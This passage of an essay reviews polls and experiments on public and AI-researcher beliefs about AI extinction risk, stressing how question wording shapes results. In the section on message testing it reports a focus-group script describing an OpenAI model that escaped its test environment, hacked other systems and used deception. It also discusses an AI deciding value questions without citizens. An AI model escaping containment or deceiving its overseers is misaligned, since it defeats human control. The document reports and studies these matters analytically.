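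The comparison works only if people keep choosing the aims. Suppose parliament tells the AI to reduce average waiting times, and it closes small rural hospitals to expand those in cities. The average falls, but a farmer now has to travel two hours to see a doctor. Whether this is a better health service depends on how much the farmer's journey should count, which is a question about values. An AI that settled it alone would be making a decision that democracy is supposed to leave to citizens.

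Gabriel argued in 2022 that when AI helps run important public institutions, it must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights, and its effects on the worst-off must get particular attention. By that standard, good average results would not be enough, and the government would also have to give the farmer reasons he could understand and challenge.

Steingrüber and Baum ask a related question about who should choose an AI's values. They think the more promising argument for a democratic choice is that it might prevent illegitimate coercion, but they doubt whether an AI's values really coerce the people who use it. The doubt is reasonable for a chatbot, since someone who dislikes its values can often switch to another, but much less so for an AI that runs the country's only health service. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts alone or voters alone may not be enough,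 and favour combining them, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

Governments have started to experiment with giving AI government power. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, and said this would rid government contracts of corruption. An AI cannot take a bribe, but someone could still bribe the people who choose its data or write its instructions. By November 2026 the heads of American AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand such power to a superintelligence.

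Any such arrangement is easier to justify if people can reverse it, but a legal right to do so is not enough. The loss of judgement that Eisikovits described in Scientific American could make reversal impossible in practice. If the health ministry dismissed its planners and relied on AI for twenty years, parliament could still vote to take the budget back, but it might find that nobody in the country knew how to draw one up.

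## What the public believes and what AI researchers believe

A parliament thinking of handing decisions to AI also has to consider what voters believe about it. In September 2026, after prominent people in the AI industry had warned that AI could kill everyone, several American pollsters asked about that fear. The results of one poll can be read as showing that 17 per cent of Americans shared it, or that 78 per cent did.

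### One fear, several majorities

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. Another 15 per cent saw a small risk and 7 per cent saw none, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

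A journalist could therefore truthfully write that 78 per cent of Americans see some risk, that 63 per cent see at least a moderate risk, that 37 per cent see at least a significant risk, or that 17 per cent are nearly certain. The question, as reported, was about what AI "could" do, so even the 17 per cent may include people who think AI could end the world but don't expect it to.

Quinnipiac University instead asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were concerned (38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat), and only 11 per cent were not concerned at all. A few months earlier, the magazine The Argument had asked registered voters whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Just 27 per cent said it was, as Jain (2026)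 reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, 13 to 15 September, 2,064 adults | How big the risk of AI destroying humanity is | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September, adults nationwide | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% at least somewhat concerned |

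These results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill everyone could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Public First that the risk is moderate, and The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The differences in wording may not explain the whole gap, because the warnings that came between the first poll and the other two may also have changed some minds.

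"Concerned" is the vaguest of the three words. It can mean that a person thinks the outcome is fairly probable, or only that it would be terrible if it happened. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how likely they thought nine possible causes of human extinction were and how concerned they were about each. Sixty-two per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely, but only 42 per cent were concerned about it, presumably because some believers expect God to end the world and are not troubled by it. For AI, the figures were close, with 44 per cent finding it at least somewhat likely and 46 per cent concerned. The 44 per cent is much higher than The Argument's 27 per cent, perhaps because "somewhat likely" is easier to agree to than "likely".

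People worry more about extinction when a survey names a cause. Before the same survey mentioned any particular threat, 43 per cent were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. Later, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. So a poll that asks only about AI will find more fear of AI than people would have mentioned unprompted.

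Asking people to choose from a list of threats has the opposite effect. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16 per cent picked "Robots / artificial intelligence". Nuclear war got 55 per cent, climate change 34, a pandemic 26 and an asteroid 22. Someone who worries about AI but worries more about three other threats would not be counted in the 16 per cent.

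### People with AI, or AI by itself

More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about machines acting on their own, which is what the extinction story describes. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In an earlier survey, from June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 63 per cent of Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 50 per cent about growing dependence on technology, while 16 per cent were very concerned about AI ending the human race.

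Safety researchers who complain that the public has learned about AI from *The Terminator* are therefore at most partly right. Still, a third of the country is a lot of people, and those who chose the humans may also worry about the machines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on another September poll, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harm covers much more than extinction, including, for example, an agent emptying someone's bank account.

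### Stopping, slowing down and keeping the lead

Large majorities want AI companies to go more slowly, but how many want them to stop depends on the other answers a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. A campaigner for a halt can report that 77 per cent want companies to slow down or stop, while an opponent can report from the same poll that 70 per cent did not choose to stop.

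In Public First's poll, 48 per cent said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue. These were the only two positions offered, so people who would have preferred to slow down had to choose one of them or neither. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The organisation's aims don't make the figure wrong, but a pause is easier to support when the question offers no alternative.

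Other polls from that autumn were less specific about what should be done. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported that 55 per cent of 1,277 adults thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. In October, 64 per cent of respondents told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research organisation, that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

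Changing a question's wording does not always change the result. In its April 2023 survey, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. The plain version got 57 per cent support. A version that quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks" got 61 per cent, and one that quoted both the warning and its critics got 60 per cent. These differences are within the survey's margin of error. The added arguments apparently had little effect, perhaps because people already had a view or did not read closely.

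Answers seem to change more when the question mentions what people might give up for safety. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (Civita, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14 per cent did the reverse. In the Reuters poll, 73 per cent chose safe and responsible development and 23 per cent chose keeping a lead over other countries. Public First asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in order to make AI safer. According to Sputnik, 43 per cent accepted this, while 37 per cent would rather take the risk and keep the lead. The questions differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with many people wanting safety without having thought about falling behind other countries to get it.

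### From a shared fear to a partisan one

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", so we can use its polls to see whether fear of extinction has grown.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs. Concern fell by about ten points after the initial attention to ChatGPT, then rose most of the way back. The rise between March and June 2025 is about as large as chance could produce with samples of around 1,100 people, so by itself it is weak evidence of a real change.

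Concern has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

This gap seems to have opened recently. In the August 2025 list of causes of extinction, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI. Republicans were not necessarily more afraid, because respondents had only three choices and 56 per cent of Democrats used one on climate change, against 12 per cent of Republicans. Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies of how people reason, asked Americans about 16 AI worries in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no significant effect on their overall concern. But by September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats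 and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

President Trump has dismissed the warnings, which may have encouraged his supporters to do the same and his opponents to take them more seriously, though none of these surveys tests that explanation. The two parties' voters still have a good deal in common. In the Politico poll, 60 per cent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 per cent of those who voted for Kamala Harris. Forty-four per cent of Trump voters wanted a pause, while 31 per cent of the population as a whole wanted to carry on.

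Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked general unease about AI since 2021 by asking whether its growing use in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, including in June 2026. Fear of extinction fell and rose again during the same years, so the two attitudes are at least partly separate.

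### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries Pew surveyed. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 34 per cent. The United States was near the top at 50 per cent, and South Korea was lowest at 16 per cent.

The polling company Ipsos found a related split in a survey of 23,000 adults in 30 countries. People in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia were more nervous about AI, and less excited, than people in the largest economies of the European Union, according to Booth (2025), in *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds*. The difference appeared to be linked to trust in governments to regulate the technology. Neither survey asked about films such as *The Terminator*, and people in France and Germany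 have seen them too, so these results don't show that Hollywood caused the difference.

Both surveys are about AI in general. Polls about extinction are rarer outside the United States, and the British evidence again shows how much answers depend on prompting. When the research group Rethink Priorities let Britons name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, 9 per cent mentioned AI and 58 per cent mentioned climate change. The title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates that unease is growing in Britain too, but people can worry about AI's effect on jobs or schools without thinking about extinction.

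### Believing it and ranking it

People who tell a pollster that AI may end humanity may not otherwise think about it much. Researchers use the word salience for how high an issue ranks among people's concerns. Jain's survey for The Argument measured belief and salience in the same 3,008 voters. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

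If 25 of the 27 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely left AI out, the other 2 points ranked it highly, or about 7 per cent of that group. Another 4 per cent of voters ranked AI highly but did not think extinction likely, or about 5 per cent of the 73 per cent who held that view. Rounding makes both figures imprecise, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

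Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter limited to two issues may choose prices and health care because those problems affect her now. She may also doubt that her vote could affect AI, or see no difference between the parties. But the result does suggest that some of the belief is shallow, since people who really expect a disaster would normally want to talk about preventing it.

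The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI risk, found something similar in a larger 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among their worries, but many expected it to worsen issues they ranked higher, such as jobs. This suggests that AI is more likely to become an important issue as part of an existing worry than as a separate fear of extinction.

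Jain has a little evidence for that idea. When asked about individual industries, most voters opposed banning automation in all but software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI had affected most. Pew also found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026.

Attention had increased by September, when 69 per cent of respondents to the Reuters poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People can follow a story for a few weeks without basing their vote on it, so The Argument's question would still need to be repeated.

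### What people think AI is

People's answers to questions about AI depend on what they think the term means. For *Scary Robots*, their 2019 British survey, Cave and colleagues asked 1,078 people to explain it. Only 42 per cent gave a plausible definition, and 25 per cent said it meant robots. Pollsters sometimes group the two together as well. YouGov's 2025 list of possible causes of human extinction offered robots and AI as a single answer, so we can't tell how many of the 16 per cent who chose it were picturing an armed humanoid robot.

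Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. In August 2025, 62 per cent told YouGov that they understood what AI is at least a fair amount. Among adults under 30, 34 per cent said they understood it a great deal, compared with 5 per cent of those over 65. Rating your own knowledge is easier than defining a term, so comparing these figures with the 42 per cent does not show that understanding has improved.

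In surveys, people who know more about AI or use it more often are more likely to fear that it will cause human extinction, which suggests that the fear does not come mainly from ignorance. In late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. In April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Age explains some of this, because young people use AI more and were also twice as likely as pensioners to fear that it would cause extinction. Even so, in June 2025 half of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, about twice as many as expected it to be bad.

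More Americans think that AI might be conscious than believe that it is. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate whether ChatGPT was capable of experience. Two-thirds answered above the bottom of the scale, allowing at least some possibility that it was, and those who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, however, only about one in five Americans said that any existing AI was sentient.

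Dreksler and colleagues put the forecasting questions from their 2024 survey of AI researchers to 838 members of the American public as well.

| Median estimate | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| It will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| It will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| It will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The public was more likely than AI researchers to believe that conscious AI already existed, and also more likely to believe that it never would. Otherwise the two groups held similar views, which gives little support to the idea that ordinary people imagine conscious machines while experts know better. Few people worry that AI might suffer, however. Of the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, this one worried people least.

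### What AI researchers believe

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they surveyed 2,778 people in the autumn of 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 per cent of those contacted responded.

One survey question asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. The median for extinction alone should be lower, since the question also covered disempowerment, but journalists often describe the answers as estimates of extinction.

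Researchers also make the conjunction mistake. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more probable than the same outcome from AI advances in general, but the median answer was 10 per cent, double that for the broader question. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

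In a widely watched 2023 talk, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure came from an earlier version of the narrower question, which 162 people answered in a 2022 survey. That question asked about extinction or disempowerment, but Harris and Raskin mentioned only extinction.

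The forecast dates depended even more on wording. The median researcher expected an even chance by 2047 that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. These estimates are also old. The median for tasks was 2060 in the previous year's survey, and AI has advanced a great deal since the later survey.

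Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the intelligence explosion, the idea behind the Singularity story. They described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half of the researchers gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly right, but fewer than a third thought it likely. The 2023 results differed little from those of the first survey in 2016. Pollsters have asked the public about extinction far more often than about an intelligence explosion, so it is hard to say whether the public finds the Singularity story more or less believable than researchers do.

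Field's 2025 survey suggests one reason the experts disagree. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those in the first group tend to think of danger as misuse or bad engineering, and to think the second group is mistaking a tool for an agent. Even so, 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample was small and few people replied, so the two outlooks are a better guide to the dispute than the percentage is.

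None of these surveys has a representative sample, and researchers who care about the future of AI may be more likely to respond. The surveys are still a better guide to the field than individual warnings. Reuters reported alongside its poll that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5 per cent over the next hundred years. Opinion may have moved closer to Hubinger's since 2023, and a new survey could show whether it has.

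### Where the two groups differ

Comparisons between experts and the public often use different questions for each group, which is a reason to doubt them. Pew avoided this in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by asking 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024.

| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
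| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

Experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI in general. Many of them earn a living from AI, which gives them knowledge of it but also a motive to see it favorably. The two groups hold nearly the same views on regulation, so a politician who wanted to ignore public demands for stricter rules could not cite the experts for support.

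The public's and researchers' estimates of extinction risk are harder to compare. Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent, three times the researchers' 5 per cent. The public therefore looks more pessimistic, even though its question covered a narrower outcome and a shorter period.

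People are bad at expressing small probabilities as percentages, though, and many write down 5 or 10 to mean "not very likely". The Forecasting Research Institute tested this while preparing *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). When it let people answer in odds and gave them examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, to compare with, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million. A drop that large reflects how the question was asked, not a change in what people believe. The public's 15 per cent therefore doesn't show that ordinary people are three times as frightened as researchers, and the researchers' 5 per cent may be partly unreliable for the same reason.

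Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference to whether people worry about human extinction. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race, 41 per cent said they were, as did 43 per cent of those who had ever worked in technology.

The public and AI researchers also have similar top concerns. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73 per cent each for dangerous groups building powerful weapons and rulers controlling their populations. All four scenarios involve people using AI. The public put deepfakes above extinction in 2025 and human misuse above autonomous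 agents in 2026.

The median researcher of 2023, with an estimate of 5 per cent, could also have answered the 2026 polls as Rosa did. She could have told Quinnipiac that she was very concerned about human survival and told The Argument that extinction was unlikely. She would then have been part of the frightened majority in one headline but not in the other.

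## What experiments show about the effect of the stories

Polls show that many people fear extinction from AI, but they don't show whether the extinction story caused that fear, because people who already fear AI may read more frightening articles about it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random what each person reads. If the groups then give different answers, the reading is probably the reason. Only a few such experiments deal with AI, and nearly all of them are about the extinction story.

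### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, ran the largest of these experiments. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern or resources away from AI's present harms. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran three studies between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about catastrophe, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which kept them from picking the best-looking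 results afterwards.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average answers. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Question | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause a catastrophe? (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Could AI cause present harms? (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| How likely are present harms? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
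| How great would their impact be? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points and not significant after the correction. In Study 1, the headlines also made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause present harms, whereas a distraction effect would have made them less willing.

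One result did provide some evidence of distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. Taken alone, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that study. If someone tests 27 independent effects and none is real, there is about a 75 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual test. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

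The result missed the limit by only a thousandth, which is a poor reason to ignore it, but Study 3 provides a better one. When 4,800 new participants answered the question in that study, ratings rose by 0.11 instead of falling. The published p-value implies a plausible range for the effect of about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall of 0.42. Participants in Study 3 also rated every harm on the list, while those in Study 2 rated one at random, so the later measure was probably more reliable. Some doubt remains because half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American.

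Even if the fall was real, distraction may not have caused it. Participants rated how significant a harm would be if it happened, and a biased hiring program may seem less significant to someone who has just read about the end of the world.

A more basic limit is that participants can rate every risk ten out of ten without having to choose between them, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about attention, which is scarce. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks and invited them to sign a petition, but they base their article's conclusion on the ratings. The ratings are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or false information. Hoes is more cautious than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"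 come at the expense of present ones.

### Humanlike words and alarming content

Some critics attribute the extinction story's appeal to language that describes AI as if it were human. Readers who are repeatedly told that chatbots "think" and "decide" may start to imagine a mind that could turn on people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of such language, describes this effect as possible but in need of testing.

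*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 815 Americans. Participants answered surveys before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups read neutral articles about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems, in either humanlike or plain wording. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

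A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Hou and colleagues report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors, where a factor of 10 means the results are ten times as probable if the reading had an effect as if it had none. Readers became more negative about whether AI is good for society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (37). The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, which is central to the extinction story.

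These comparisons have no control group, because they only compare readers' earlier answers with their later ones. This matters most for safety testing, where the second survey asked different questions from the first and everyone answered them in the same order. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

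The Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7, and elsewhere in the paper they call a Bayes factor of 2.9 weak evidence.

Changing every "thinks" to "computes" would therefore probably do little to calm readers, at least in one sitting. The content of the articles affected readers much more than this wording did.

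### Arguments on a stage and on a screen

In March 2026 Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that asked attendees, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

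The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 per cent, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. Estimates shifted most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised theirs and none of whom lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but that is too few people to mean much.

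The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023. The study had no control group. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey, and 40 answered only the first survey, perhaps because they disliked the talk and left. Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper, so he also had an interest in the result. A talk can probably persuade newcomers, but an equally good talk against the book might have moved the same people the other way.

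AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal survey of about 570 Americans, who estimated the risk of human extinction or disempowerment from AI, read one short argument and estimated it again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. When the organisers printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it.

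Much of this movement may be noise. The organisers included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants found it more compelling than most of the real ones. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader of the results suggested that this was because it mentioned an expert figure of 5 per cent, which was below the participants' starting median of 11 per cent.

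### What moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, and finally existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

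Unlike ratings, this method forces people to choose, but it only ranks the themes, so existential risk could come last whether all six were strong or weak. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, and a badly chosen message could have done the same to existential risk. Participants also had to predict what would move them, and nobody checked whether they acted.

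The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations. They want to build public pressure for AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last, but the result supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday worries first.

They draw on psychology to explain the ranking. According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing them. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. For example, something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but most people's first guess is far lower. Finally, people engage more with information that relates to themselves, and an AI takeover is harder to relate to than a job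 or a child.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for these explanations in the case of AI, and their results fit some better than others. If people avoided thoughts of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, and messages about children should have done worse, since focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Misjudging exponential growth might explain why someone thinks a takeover is far off, but not why they find inequality uninspiring. Personal relevance fits best, because it accounts for both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

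Making a risk feel personal does not always change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with about 1,900 people, neither of them about AI risk. Some participants wrote a story, with an AI's help, about how cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. Others read an expert's account. Writing made the risk feel closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16.

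Real incidents may also persuade people because we often judge how likely something is by how easily we can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Participants then stopped treating warnings of catastrophe as fearmongering.

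Engagious, a message-testing firm, used small groups with no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so its finding is weak evidence. It is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, in which expert opinion also failed to persuade people. Participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* after the script mentioned Hollywood. Films may therefore make the danger easier to imagine by giving people examples, although Trippenbach and colleagues worry that the same films make it look like fiction.

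Engagious also tested a script close to the Singularity story, with promises of exponential improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims.

### After a single sitting

All these studies asked for people's opinions soon after they had read or heard something, and none checked whether a change lasted. Outside a study, people encounter the extinction story repeatedly. A quarter-point rise could become a large change if each new headline added to it, or it could disappear within a day.

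Repetition is becoming more common because campaigners now pay for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and that an episode of the channel SciShow sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI got 1.8 million. Unlike the audience at Harvard, many of these viewers presumably came for the creator and not for the subject.

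In a climate experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), emotional stories about the future made participants feel more for people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to charity.

Researchers could better test the extinction story's effect by sending some people a video about it every week for six months and sending others videos about something else. A year later, they could compare the two groups' beliefs, donations, letters to politicians and votes. This would be expensive, and many participants would drop out, but it would be much closer to how people encounter the story in ordinary life.

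### Distraction beyond the individual

Critics who call the extinction story a distraction seldom mean that it distracts only individuals. Richards and colleagues worry in their essay that it could distract regulators and researchers, as well as the public, from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. Headline experiments can't test this, because a newspaper or a foundation can shift attention from one subject to another without anyone on its staff changing their mind about either.

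Bareis and colleagues present the critics' case that institutions can use up limited money, expertise and time on speculation. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has described how this happens. Someone says that if a machine ever escaped human control, the result would be terrible. Soon people are discussing how to prepare for the escape and no longer treat it as hypothetical. Because the imagined harm is total, it seems more important than any real one, such as police using AI against vulnerable groups, or a society's dependence on systems that a few companies own. Companies may also benefit if they can present themselves as guardians against a future danger while facing less pressure over their current products.

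*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the distraction argument into steps and asks for evidence of each. One step is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, some of that money could pay for work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the demand for evidence is still reasonable, and it applies equally to people who assert that concern about extinction doesn't compete with concern about present harms.

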